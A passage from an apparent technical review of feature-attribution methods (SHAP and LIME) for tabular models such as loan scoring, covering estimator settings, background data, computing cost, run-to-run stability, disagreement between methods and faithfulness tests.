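The argument depends mostly on the Rashomon property. Correlation alone doesn't guarantee this property, because one of two correlated features may be so much more useful that every trained model ranks it first. The property is most plausible when the features are nearly interchangeable, as constructed features can be. In one simulation, a time series and its five-step rolling average had a correlation of 0.996, and their order differed between retrained models about half the time.

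Conditional filling doesn't generally avoid the problem. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are jointly normal with means of 0, equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, and both equal 1 in the case being explained. Their conditional scores are then 0.55 and 0.45 for the model f = x₁, and 0.45 and 0.55 for f = x₂. The order of the features still flips between the models, but the gap between their scores is much smaller than with marginal filling, and it disappears when the columns are exact copies.

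Caraker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in theory for features with equal and symmetric causal roles. Their experiment is weaker evidence because it used the SHAP package's interventional mode, which they acknowledge is not a definitive test of conditional scores. Their results also conflict on how different two features must be before their ranking becomes stable. For features with a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differ by 0.2, the flip rate is 48% in one table and zero in another.

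The theorem's proof was checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The formalization contains 305 theorems and lemmas and rests on 16 axioms, but the central theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. The work also uncovered two contradictions in an earlier version of the axioms.

Lean verifies that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but not that the axioms describe real software. For boosted trees, the axioms imply that at a correlation of 0.9 the dominant feature in a group is 5.26 times as important as the others. They treat importance as proportional to how often the trees split on a feature, but the measured ratio of splits was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. This gap doesn't affect the central theorem, but it is a reason to treat the paper's numerical predictions with caution.

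Caraker and colleagues recommend training several models with different random seeds, averaging each feature's importance across them, and reporting a tie when the data can't separate two features. This gives up completeness in exchange for stability. For a 5% chance of getting a pair in the wrong order, their formula requires about 2.71 × (σ/Δ)² models, where Δ is the average difference in importance between the two features and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. That comes to 11 models if Δ is half of σ, and 271 if it is a tenth of σ.

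Averaging suits a researcher who wants to know which features matter for a prediction task in general. It is less suited to explaining a decision about one applicant, because the lender used one particular model. That model may rely on debt even if debt and the ratio are equally important on average across 25 models.

### Choosing a remedy

The simplest remedy is to drop redundant columns and retrain the model. If the loan model receives only the ratio and income, a row with a ratio of 0.5 and an income of 50 is possible, because it describes someone who owes 25. Hiding the debt column from the explanation would not solve the problem if the model still used it. Dropping a column can reduce accuracy, even when the remaining columns determine its value exactly, because some models can't easily learn to compute a ratio. The team should compare the original and retrained models on held-out data.

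If the model needs all three columns, the team can treat debt, income and the ratio as one group. All three values then come from the same person, so the ratio always matches the debt and income, and both versions of the loan model get the same group score.

Explaining the whole pipeline in terms of its raw inputs also makes the two versions' scores agree and keeps debt and income separate. This prevents contradictions between a constructed feature and its inputs, but the inputs themselves can still be combined in unlikely ways. For example, an altered row could pair the largest mortgage in the data with the smallest income. A team can look for such rows by saving the rows that the tool sends to the model and checking how many resemble a real case.

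When strong correlations remain, it can help to report scores under both marginal and conditional filling. A column with a marginal score near zero and a large conditional score is probably one the model doesn't use but that is correlated with something it does. Chen and colleagues found this pattern with body mass index in a model of five-year mortality. The model didn't include body mass index, but conditional filling gave it credit because it was correlated with features such as waist circumference. An auditor can use the same comparison to look for proxies for a protected trait, although Chen and colleagues note that checking the correlations directly would also work.

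The report should state the method used to fill in absent values, the background data and, for conditional scores, the estimation method. Marginal scores for the raw inputs are usually safer for a notice to a rejected applicant, because a notice based on conditional scores could list a reason that played no part in the model's calculation.

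## Settings, computing time and upkeep

After deciding which features to score and how to fill in absent values, a team still has to choose the software's settings. SHAP and LIME both run with their default settings, but some defaults affect the scores as much as those two decisions. A default can even give a score of zero to a feature the model uses.

### Choosing a SHAP estimator

| Estimator | Works on | Method |
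|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | Tree models only | Computes the scores exactly from the structure of the trees |
| KernelSHAP | Any model | Fits a weighted regression to the outputs for a sample of coalitions |
| Permutation sampling | Any model | Averages each feature's effect over random orders of arrival |

TreeSHAP is usually the best choice for explaining a tree model in terms of its own input columns. *Explainable AI for Trees*, a 2019 paper, gives TreeSHAP's running time for one case as proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the maximum depth. Going through every coalition of features takes time proportional to T × L × M × 2^M, where M is the number of features. With 200 trees of 64 leaves, a depth of 6 and 20 features, TreeSHAP takes about 460,000 steps and the full enumeration about 268 billion.

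Shapley values take less time to compute for tree models for two reasons. First, a forest averages its trees' outputs and Shapley values are linear, so *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) can handle each tree separately and average the results. Second, only the features tested on the way to a leaf affect whether a row reaches it, so the program can count many coalitions at once. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces the computing time further, so that it grows with the tree's depth D rather than with D².

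TreeSHAP has two versions. The interventional version uses marginal filling from a background set. The path-dependent version needs no background set because it uses the number of training rows that went down each branch. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* points out that only the interventional version depends solely on the model's inputs and outputs. Two forests that always make the same predictions can therefore get different path-dependent scores. Since version 0.47, the SHAP package has defaulted to the interventional version if the user supplies background data and to the path-dependent version otherwise. Sarpong and Commey recommend the interventional version as the default for tables.

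KernelSHAP samples 2,048 coalitions plus two per feature by default, according to the SHAP documentation. That makes 2,072 for 12 features and 2,128 for 40, although 40 features can form about a trillion coalitions. Sampling more coalitions reduces the random error in the scores.

Since version 0.47, KernelSHAP has by default selected ten features and given the rest a score of zero. In a model with 40 columns, at least 30 would score zero even if the model used all 40. Patel turned feature selection off, partly because false zeros create ties in the ranking.

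Permutation sampling puts the features in a random order and switches them one at a time from a background person's values to the applicant's. Each change in the prediction is credited to the feature just switched. One order of 12 features takes 13 predictions per background person and gives one estimate of each feature's contribution. The SHAP documentation recommends a related sampling method over KernelSHAP for large background sets.

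Additive models, such as ordinary linear regression, need none of these. RDocumentation describes a shortcut for them that is exponentially faster than the general methods.

### Choosing the background data

The background rows affect computing time as well as the scores. For interventional TreeSHAP, computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows, and the SHAP documentation suggests using 100 to 1,000. For KernelSHAP, the documentation suggests using the whole training set for small problems. For larger ones, it suggests a single reference row or a k-means summary, which groups similar rows and replaces each group with its average.

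Averaging category codes can produce values that match no category. If a table stores occupations as the codes 1 to 14, a group's average might be 6.4, which isn't an occupation. One-hot encoding in Patel's pipeline would have represented a person with such a code as having no occupation, so Patel used 40 real training rows instead. Hwang and colleagues add that a k-means summary changes the quantity being estimated, because the scores compare the applicant with the summary instead of the training data.

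### Probability or log-odds

Whether an explanation uses log-odds or probability affects how to read it. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 10% risk to 23%, but a 50% risk to 73%. The choice of units can also change which feature ranks first.

Suppose an applicant has a risk of 50%, which is 0 in log-odds. The background data contain three people. One differs from the applicant only in debt and has log-odds of −6, a risk of 0.2%. The other two differ from the applicant only in income and have log-odds of −2, a risk of 12%.

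| What the program does | Debt | Income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages log-odds and reports log-odds | +2.0 | +1.3 | 3.3 |
| Averages probabilities and reports probabilities | +17 points | +25 points | 42 points |
| Averages probabilities, then converts to log-odds | +1.0 | +1.4 | 2.4 |

In log-odds, debt changes the output by 6 for one person in three, an average of 2, while income changes it by 2 for two people in three, an average of 1.3. In probability, debt changes the output by 50 points for one person and income changes it by 38 points for each of two, so income has the larger average effect.

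The first row shows TreeSHAP's default for XGBoost classifiers. The last row shows KernelSHAP's output when the model outputs probabilities and the user selects the "logit" option. Both give scores in log-odds, but they rank the features differently. TreeSHAP reports probabilities by default for scikit-learn's random forests, so anyone comparing a forest with XGBoost has to match the units first.

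### LIME's settings

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of altered copies grows, so they advise using as many as possible. The random error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes 20,000 copies instead of the default 5,000.

According to the LIME documentation, the default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. With this width and default binning, a copy that falls in a different bin in every column still gets 41% of the weight of a copy that matches in every column, regardless of the number of columns. The default explanation is therefore much less local than LIME's name suggests.

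*OptiLIME* (2020) found that narrowing the kernel lets the linear model fit the predictions better but makes repeated explanations less alike.

Switching binning off turns LIME's coefficients into slopes. It also makes LIME draw its copies around the average of the training data, unless the user sets it to draw them around the case. If an applicant is unusual, most copies drawn around the average may describe people quite unlike the applicant.

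LIME returns at most ten features by default. A missing feature may have had an effect only slightly smaller than the smallest one listed, so its absence doesn't show that the model doesn't use it.

### How a used feature can vanish from LIME

The number of bins can remove a feature from the explanation even if the model is linear. Garreau and von Luxburg derived the coefficient for this case. With p bins, it is

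β = λ × [ m* − (average of the other p − 1 bin means) ]

where λ is the feature's weight in the model and m* is the mean of the copies in the case's own bin. If the bracket is zero, the coefficient is zero, however large λ is.

In the earlier linear model, risk rises by 0.5 points per 1,000 of debt, and debts are spread evenly from 0 to 40,000. The applicant owes 22,000.

| Number of bins | Applicant's bin | Mean of that bin | Average of the other means | LIME coefficient |
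|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20,000 to 30,000 | 25,000 | 18,333 | +3.3 |
| 5 | 16,000 to 24,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 20,000 to 24,000 | 22,000 | 19,778 | +1.1 |

Garreau and von Luxburg showed the same effect with a linear model of ten features. Increasing the number of bins from four to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero for a case near the middle of the data.

A small score is reasonable for someone with an average debt, and SHAP would give this applicant only +1. With four bins, there is no middle bin, so LIME treats an average debt as high or low. With five, it does not distinguish between debts of 17,000 and 23,000. A team can detect these effects by running LIME with two different numbers of bins.

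The kernel width can have a similar effect. *Explaining the Explainer* analyses a simplified LIME that weights copies by their exact distance from the case. The model being explained was 10x₁ − 10x₂, so the two features mattered equally. With a width of 1, LIME gave them coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. With a width of 0.53, the second coefficient was close to zero.

This happens because the weighted copies are centred somewhere between the training mean and the case, at a point that depends on the width. The coefficient vanishes when that point coincides with the midpoint of the case's bin. If μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, ξ is the case's value and m is the bin's midpoint, the critical width ν satisfies

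ν² = σ² × (ξ − m) / (m − μ)

For a feature with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the third quartile bin runs from 0 to 0.67. The coefficient for a case at 0.43 is zero at a width of about 0.53. Cases between the mean and the bin's midpoint have no critical width, because the formula gives a negative number.

Default LIME doesn't have this problem with linear models, because the formula for β doesn't contain the width. For other models, changing the width can still reverse a coefficient's sign. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a nonlinear model on wine data and found a feature whose coefficient changed sign as they varied the width.

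They also state that all coefficients go to zero as the kernel width approaches zero. This conflicts with their formula for linear models. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* also argues that, without a penalty on large coefficients, LIME approaches leave-one-out, which scores each feature by removing it alone. The penalty probably explains the zeros in their experiments. With 12 columns and a width of 0.5, the 5,000 copies have a combined weight of only about 0.02, which the default penalty of 1 far outweighs. A LIME explanation full of tiny coefficients may therefore mean that the kernel is too narrow.

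### How much computing an explanation takes

With d features, Shapley's formula for each score sums over 2^(d−1) subsets of the other features. The scores share model outputs, so the whole explanation needs outputs for 2^d subsets of features, each averaged over the background rows.

| Features | Subsets per feature | Coalitions | Model evaluations with 40 background rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 256 | 10,240 |
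| 12 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 163,840 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 1,048,576 | 42 million |
| 40 | 550 billion | 1.1 trillion | 44 trillion |

Sampling coalitions saves little computing time when a model has only a few features. *kernelshap*, an R implementation of Kernel SHAP, computes exact values by default for up to eight features.

Patel's KernelSHAP explanations of 12 features used 1,500 coalitions and 40 background rows, so each needed up to 60,000 model evaluations. LIME needed 5,000. Each KernelSHAP explanation took about 2.5 seconds, so explaining all 16,281 test cases once would have taken 11 hours, and the full experiment, with nine conditions and three repeats, almost 13 days. Patel explained 120 cases instead.

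Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one data-centre GPU to explain 9,000 credit cases, or 9.6 seconds each. They used 100 background rows and 1,024 coalitions, which is 102,400 evaluations per case and 922 million in total. Five repeats, enough for a rough idea of how much the scores vary, would take five days. The two timings come from different models and machines, so they don't show which setup is more efficient. Both are manageable for a few disputed decisions but awkward for every decision a large lender makes.

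RAPIDS offers a GPU version of KernelSHAP that speeds up SHAP's own calculations, but a slow model can still limit the gain.

Newer estimators are designed to be more accurate with the same number of model evaluations. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) introduces a method that samples coalitions in proportion to their leverage scores. A coalition's leverage score measures how strongly it can influence the regression used to estimate the Shapley values. The method was more accurate than the SHAP package's optimised KernelSHAP, particularly when there were few sampled coalitions relative to the number of features.

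*Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) reduces the number of background rows instead. It uses kernel thinning to pick a small set of rows that represents the data better than a random sample of the same size. The resulting explanations were more accurate and varied less. If 20 rows chosen this way work as well as 100 random ones, each explanation needs a fifth as many model evaluations.

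### When the feature-building step is slow

An explanation in raw inputs usually rules out TreeSHAP, and a general estimator has to rerun the feature-building step T at every query.

Scaling and ratios add almost no computing time, and a small autoencoder can process thousands of rows at once. But if T calls a language model for every row and each call takes a second, explaining one applicant's result with 60,000 queries takes almost 17 hours. Running the calls in parallel shortens the wait, but at a tenth of a cent per call, each explanation still costs $60.

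This applies only if the language model fills in the feature values, as in Barlier and Skrlj's book reviews. If the model instead wrote a formula or a Python rule during development, T is ordinary code and runs quickly.

Storing the language model's answers can also greatly reduce the number of calls. If the model reads only the text of a review, and SHAP treats that text as one feature, every altered row contains either the explained review or one of the 40 background reviews. The program then needs 41 answers instead of 60,000, and it can reuse 40 of them for the next case. If the model reads three fields that SHAP scores separately, each background row can produce six new mixtures, so a case needs up to 241 new calls. Storing answers helps much less when LIME deletes words from the text, since nearly all of its 5,000 copies may be different.

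Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, consider models that a user can query only a limited number of times. One option is to compute SHAP scores for a few cases and train a second model to predict the scores for the rest. They report that these predictions agree closely with SHAP when the second model is trained on as few as two explained cases. Their own system estimates scores without querying the original model. But predictions alone don't determine the Shapley values, so it can only estimate which scores are most plausible given the data and predictions. A lender shouldn't use such an estimate to tell an applicant what its model relied on.

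### Keeping explanations up to date

A team may have to defend an explanation months later, when an applicant disputes a refusal or an auditor asks for it again. By then the team may have retrained the model, changed T or updated the software. A transparent model avoids some, but not all, of the resulting work.

| Task | Opaque model with SHAP or LIME | Transparent model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each version of the model and T | Yes | Yes |
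| Maintain feature names, units and definitions | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the background or training data behind the scores | Usually | Only if the explanation compares people with an average |
| Record the estimator, its settings and the software version | Yes | No |
| Store random seeds and the finished scores | Yes, if the tool samples | No |
| After retraining | Rerun the explanations and repeat the checks | Read the new rules or weights |
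| Have someone who knows the data review the result | Yes | Yes |

Software versions belong on the list because an update can change the scores even if the model stays the same. SHAP 0.47 changed the defaults of both KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP. ModelOriented lists two fixed bugs in R functions for SHAP, one in the calculation of KernelSHAP's weights and one that made the functions ignore the random selection of background rows.

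LIME has no fixed seed by default. Patel derived a separate seed for each case and repeat, so that anyone could reproduce a single explanation without rerunning the whole batch. Patel also recorded a hash, a short code computed from every split and leaf value in the forest, and checked it afterwards to confirm that the model hadn't changed. However, Hwang and colleagues found that the seed for KernelSHAP's coalitions had no effect when the program sampled only some of them, so it is safer to save the scores given to the applicant as well.

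After a team retrains the model, existing explanations still describe the decisions they were made for, but new decisions need new explanations. The team also has to keep the old model, T and background data for as long as someone may challenge a decision made with them.

If an explanation changes unexpectedly, a team can use Sarpong and Commey's procedure for comparing methods to find out why. The team first checks that both explanations use the same output units and features. It then compares the background data and how absent values are filled in, and reruns both explanations with a larger computing budget to measure the estimation error. The team needs to look for another cause, such as a change in the model, only if the difference remains after these checks.

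With a transparent model, much of the work comes at the start, when the team has to find a few good features and test whether a simple model is accurate enough. The advantage is smaller if the features are latent or a language model fills in their values, because someone still has to maintain and check T. The saving is clearest when the features are named and stable. For example, if a team retrained Butler and colleagues' ten-condition credit model on the same conditions, a reviewer would have to read ten new weights but wouldn't have to deal with background data, seeds or sampling error.

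## Whether repeated runs give the same explanation

A lender that explains the same refusal twice can get two different lists of reasons. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's variants, points out that people who see an explanation change don't know which part of the process caused it. There are four candidates, and a team can tell them apart by changing one at a time:

| Source of change | What to vary | What to keep fixed |
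|---|---|---|
| The tool's sampling | Seed for SHAP's coalitions or LIME's altered copies | Model, case, background rows |
| The background rows | Seed for drawing the rows | Model, case, coalitions |
| Retraining | Training seed | Case, background rows, tool's seed |
| The choice of tool | SHAP or LIME | Model, case, features, output units |

Exact calculation removes only the first source of variation. TreeSHAP with a saved background set gives the same scores every time, but changing the background set would change them.

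The results of a stability test therefore depend on what the testers keep fixed. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) took 50 cases from each of four datasets and explained each case 50 times, always with the same background data. On two of the datasets, SHAP's scores for a random forest were practically identical in every run. Studies that redraw the background data have found much more variation.

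### Redrawing SHAP's background rows

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang and colleagues used two small datasets, German Credit (988 rows) and Diabetes (392), and two large ones, ACS Income (45,960) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000). On each, they trained a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and two neural networks, one of them a transformer designed for tables. They kept each model fixed and explained each test case five times, drawing 100 new background rows for each run. They also retrained the models with different seeds while keeping the explainer's settings fixed.

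Five runs make ten pairs to compare. For the transformer with redrawn background rows, the results were:

| Dataset | Run pairs with different leading features | Cases whose leading feature changed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On the two small datasets, the feature with the largest average score ranked first in about 96 to 97% of runs. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting whether borrowers will fall seriously behind on payments, it ranked first in only 70.2%. Two thirds of those borrowers would have received a different main reason in at least one of the five runs.

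The background rows probably cause the differences between runs. Give Me Some Credit has ten features, so the budget of 1,024 covered every possible coalition and none had to be sampled. Using more background rows also made the runs agree more often. The top three features differed in 49% of run pairs with 100 rows and in 19% with 1,600. Choosing 100 representative rows by kernel thinning helped less, lowering the 42.9% in the table to 32.0%.

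German Credit has 16 features, which form 65,536 coalitions, and KernelSHAP sampled at most 1,024 of them. Even when every run used the whole training set as background data, the top three features changed in about 9 to 13% of run pairs for the neural networks. The sampling of coalitions must have caused these changes, because the background rows were the same each time. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully control the coalition seed, so their German Credit results with 100 background rows combine variation from the choice of rows and the sampling of coalitions.

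Retraining generally changed explanations more than redrawing the background rows did on the small datasets, and less on the large ones, though some models were exceptions. This pattern is consistent with small training sets leaving more room for models to differ. The study examined only 100 background rows in depth and tested only SHAP.

### Small changes in scores can reorder the features

Suppose one run gives debt 3.1 points, income 3.0 and savings 2.9, and the next gives 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1. No score has moved by more than 0.2 points, but the order has reversed. The two sets of scores would be nearly identical by a distance measure, even though an applicant would see a different main reason.

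Hwang and colleagues found this pattern throughout their data. With 100 background rows, the distance between two runs exceeded their threshold in roughly 0% of comparisons, even where the top three often changed. They set the thresholds by simulating random scores and rankings, and warn that the thresholds depend on the parameters chosen.

The distance threshold is also harder to cross than the top-three threshold. With ten features, the paper's formula sets it at about 12.5 percentage points of predicted probability. Only 6.7% of borrowers in Give Me Some Credit fell seriously behind, so most scores are probably too small for two runs to differ by that much. Any change in which features are in the top three, however, crosses the other threshold. Comparing 0% with 49% therefore exaggerates how much a distance measure misses, but a small distance still doesn't guarantee a stable ranking.

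### Stable scores that differ from the reference

A k-means background greatly reduced the variation between runs, but it compares the case with group averages instead of real people. Suppose a tree adds 10 points of risk when debt is above 30, and a group contains two people who owe 10 and 40. The tree adds an average of 5 points for these two people, but 0 points for their average debt of 25. Rerunning the tool won't reveal this difference if k-means produces the same groups each time.

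Hwang and colleagues compared each method with a reference that used the full training set. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the reference in 89% of comparisons with k-means, 16% with kernel thinning and 6% with random rows. A team that checked only for stability would have picked k-means. The neural network comparisons are less clear because some models gave different outputs in the reference runs.

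They describe the k-means scores as measuring something different rather than as errors. That is reasonable if the team wants to compare an applicant with a few typical profiles. But the scores can be misleading if the report says that they compare the applicant with past borrowers.

### Confident predictions can have unstable explanations

Hwang and colleagues found that predictions near 0% or 100% generally had more stable explanations than predictions near 50%, but not always. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations for several types of model varied more when the prediction was below 10% or above 90% than when it was between 40% and 60%.

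A ranking is stable when the gaps between scores are large compared with the variation between runs, but even a confident prediction can have small gaps. If an applicant's predicted risk is 3% and the average is 7%, the SHAP scores for ten features must add up to only −4 points. The two largest scores might be −1.2 and −1.1, so a shift of just over 0.1 points would be enough to swap them. Hwang and colleagues suggest that small gaps may explain their results, but they didn't test this separately.

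### Retraining the model

Retraining a model can change its explanations because the new model itself uses the features differently. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three sources of randomness in neural-network training: the initial weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They trained 100 networks for each setting and compared explanations only where two networks predicted the same class. On the tabular datasets, changing the initial weights generally produced the least overlap between the networks' top features. They used four explanation methods designed for neural networks, so the size of the effect may differ for SHAP and LIME.

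Some types of model give more repeatable explanations than others. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained each model 100 times to predict whether a shipment would go by air or by surface transport. They ranked 47 features by average SHAP score in each of the first 20 runs and measured how much the top five features overlapped between runs, where 1 means identical sets and 0 means no shared features. The average overlap was 0.80 for gradient-boosted trees and 0.76 for random forests, but only 0.38 for one of the neural networks. Each retraining also used a new split of the data, so these figures reflect changes in the data as well as in the training seed.

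Their results also show why a correlation across all features can mislead. By that measure, logistic regression was the most stable model, because the tree models reordered the many features that barely mattered. Correlations between different types of model were 0.83 to 0.98, but the overlap between their top five features averaged only 0.44.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) is a larger comparison of model types, covering 24 datasets. It compared SHAP rankings for pairs of models that predicted the same class. In 35.4% of comparisons, the correlation between the rankings was below 0.5. Rankings from a tree model and a linear model agreed less than rankings from two tree models. But two models that predict the same class may still estimate very different risks, such as 51% and 95%, and SHAP should then give different scores.

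An explanation of a past decision isn't wrong just because retraining the model would change it. The change matters when a team claims that debt is the main cause of high predicted risk in general, or when applicants will compare explanations from before and after an update. Caraker and colleagues proved that when features are nearly interchangeable, no complete ranking can stay faithful to every retrained model.

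### LIME's random copies and the proposed repairs

LIME's altered copies differ in every run, although it has no background rows to redraw. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes that, for tables, drawing a value inside each bin adds a second random step. Fixing the seed makes the result repeatable but no more accurate, and hides how much the result would change with another seed.

LIME's explanations usually vary more between runs than SHAP's when the model stays the same. Patel found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between repeats. Conti and colleagues ranked features by score and measured how far down the ranking the scores stayed clearly separated over 50 runs. For a random forest, SHAP matched or beat LIME in 74 to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset, while LIME matched or beat SHAP in 0 to 36%.

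The simplest way to make repeated runs agree more closely is to draw more copies. *BayLIME* (2020) argues that this can be impractical because querying the model takes up most of the computing time, and instead combines the copies with prior knowledge about the features. *S-LIME* (2021) uses a statistical test to decide how many copies each case needs, so it needs fewer queries when the important features stand out and more when features are close in importance.

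*GLIME* (2023) reports that two seeds gave visibly different explanations even with 16,384 copies. It attributes this mainly to tiny proximity weights combined with the penalty on large coefficients. Together, they can shrink the coefficients until noise determines their order. GLIME builds the weights into the sampling, so it draws more copies closer to the original input. The problem should be less severe for tables, where the default kernel is wide.

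Other fixes avoid random copies. D-LIME, a deterministic version of LIME, groups the training rows by similarity and fits its linear model to real rows near the case. *OptiLIME* warns that this can approximate the model badly where there are few training rows. *ITL-LIME* (2025) also uses real rows, including some from a related dataset. In one of its comparisons, repeated runs of ITL-LIME selected the same features every time, while the overlap between runs was 97% for BayLIME and 95% for S-LIME. Perfect agreement is unsurprising when a method reuses the same rows, and it doesn't show that the linear model fits.

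*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) found that replacing LIME's linear model with a more flexible one can improve the fit but make the explanations vary more between runs. A team should therefore check any change to LIME for both fit and stability.

### When different tools disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. The data scientists mostly cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one said that scores from different methods were not directly comparable.

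Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on a neural network's gradients, using two tabular datasets, one dataset of news texts and one of images. To keep sampling error from causing the disagreement, they increased the sample sizes until the scores stabilized. For COMPAS, KernelSHAP used all 128 coalitions of the seven features.

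The methods still disagreed. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for several defendants. On news texts, most pairs ranked fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much more on images, where they scored whole regions and shared 95% of the top features.

In a separate study, 25 people saw pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on. When they saw a disagreement, they often chose a method for its theory or publication date, or because its explanation matched their intuition. None of these reasons shows which explanation describes the model better.

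Later work has focused on why the methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which method is correct usually makes no sense, because the methods calculate different quantities. The applicant in the first section had a SHAP value of +4 for income and a negative LIME slope, and both were right. *GRANITE* (2026) considers two causes of disagreement, which are that the methods treat joint effects differently and treat correlated features differently. It splits the data into regions where these differences matter less. In the loan pipeline, for example, debt divided by income is almost a fixed multiple of debt among people with similar incomes, so there is little joint effect to share between debt and income.

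*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This may make a future model easier to explain, but it can't resolve a disagreement about a decision an existing model has made. Agreement between two tools doesn't prove that either is faithful, since both may query the model on the same kind of impossible rows.

### Reporting several runs

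A team can measure and report the variation as follows:

1. Fix the model, the case, the features and the output units.
2. Run the tool at least five times with the same background rows and different sampling seeds. The typical change in each score is the noise floor for sampling, as in Patel's experiment. An exact method needs only one run here.
3. For SHAP, draw new background rows at least five times, keeping everything else fixed. This gives a second noise floor.
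4. Retrain the model with several seeds only if the report makes claims about more than this one model.
5. For each feature, report the median score, the range, and the share of runs in which it was in the top three. Keep the results of steps 2, 3 and 4 separate.
6. If the gap between two features is smaller than the noise floor, report them as tied.

Hwang and colleagues give an example of such a report for an applicant in German Credit whom the transformer rated a bad risk with a probability of 94%. The scores are in percentage points:

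| Feature | Median | Range | Ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 5.5 | 2.8 to 6.5 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 5.0 | 2.5 to 6.5 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 4.2 | 1.8 to 8.8 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 3.8 | 0.5 to 4.7 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 2.0 | 1.5 to 7.0 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.4 | 0.4 to 8.4 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

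They call a feature stable if it is in the top three in at least four of five runs, and no feature meets that standard here. A single run could have ranked existing credits among the main reasons, although their median score is close to zero. This case is unusually bad, since the median applicant in the dataset had three stable features.

The four-of-five rule is only an illustration, and five runs is a small sample. A feature that makes the top three in 60% of all possible runs would pass the rule about a third of the time. If the rule required 16 of 20 runs, the same feature would pass about 5% of the time.

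*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) presents a stricter check, which tests whether the top features would stay on top with unlimited sampling. Its procedures can also keep sampling until the ranking passes, while holding the error rate within a chosen limit, such as 10%. Repeating an ordinary significance test until it succeeds would not keep the error rate within that limit, because each extra test is another chance of a false success.

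If the top three remain unsettled, the team should use more coalitions, copies or background rows, depending on which noise floor is larger. Averaging the runs from step 3 already reduces the noise from background rows. When SHAP covers every coalition, averaging five explanations, each based on a different 100 rows, gives the same scores as one explanation based on all 500. The applicant should therefore get the average rather than the first run's result. If two features are still tied, the notice can name both without ranking them.

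## Testing whether an explanation matches what the model uses

An explanation can be the same on every run and still be wrong about the model. The total of SHAP's scores and the fit that LIME reports are both weak evidence that an explanation is right. SHAP's scores have the right total by construction, but the equal split of the loan applicant's ratio also had the right total, and it ranked the features in the wrong order. LIME measures how well its linear model fits only on the altered copies that it drew, and Patel found that this fit hardly changed when binning changed the coefficients.

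Readers' ratings don't establish whether an explanation matches what the model uses either. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including faithfulness. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with people's. But the language model saw only the explanation, the prediction and some context, and never queried the model being explained, so it could rate only how faithful an explanation looked.

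### Synthetic data with known contributions

A tester can generate data from a formula they wrote, so they know which features matter in the data. They then train a model on the data, explain its predictions and compare the feature scores with the formula.

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, May 2026) includes a benchmark of this kind. It has three tasks, each with 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. Each row is labeled with the class that has the highest score after random noise is added. In the linear task, the scores are weighted sums of five features. The sparse task uses curved formulas such as sin(x₀) + x₁², and the interaction task uses products, as in x₀x₁ + x₂. The other 14 or 15 features, depending on the task, are pure noise.

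Katakam trained a neural network on each task and measured three things:

- Spearman correlation compares the order of the features in the explanation with their true order. It is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation.
- Top-k precision is the share of the k truly most important features that the explanation also places in its top k. Here k is the number of features that aren't noise, 5 or 6.
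- Noise mass is the share of the total score, ignoring signs, that goes to features with no true contribution.

Random scores on the linear task would average about 0, 0.25 and 0.75.

| Task | Method | Spearman | Top-k precision | Noise mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.642 | 0.801 | 0.160 |
| Linear | LIME | 0.696 | 0.915 | 0.172 |
| Linear | AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.895 | 0.066 |
| Sparse | SHAP | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.409 |
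| Sparse | LIME | 0.358 | 0.423 | 0.619 |
| Sparse | AGOP-IxG | 0.516 | 0.514 | 0.244 |
| Interaction | SHAP | 0.466 | 0.478 | 0.496 |
| Interaction | LIME | 0.230 | 0.367 | 0.629 |
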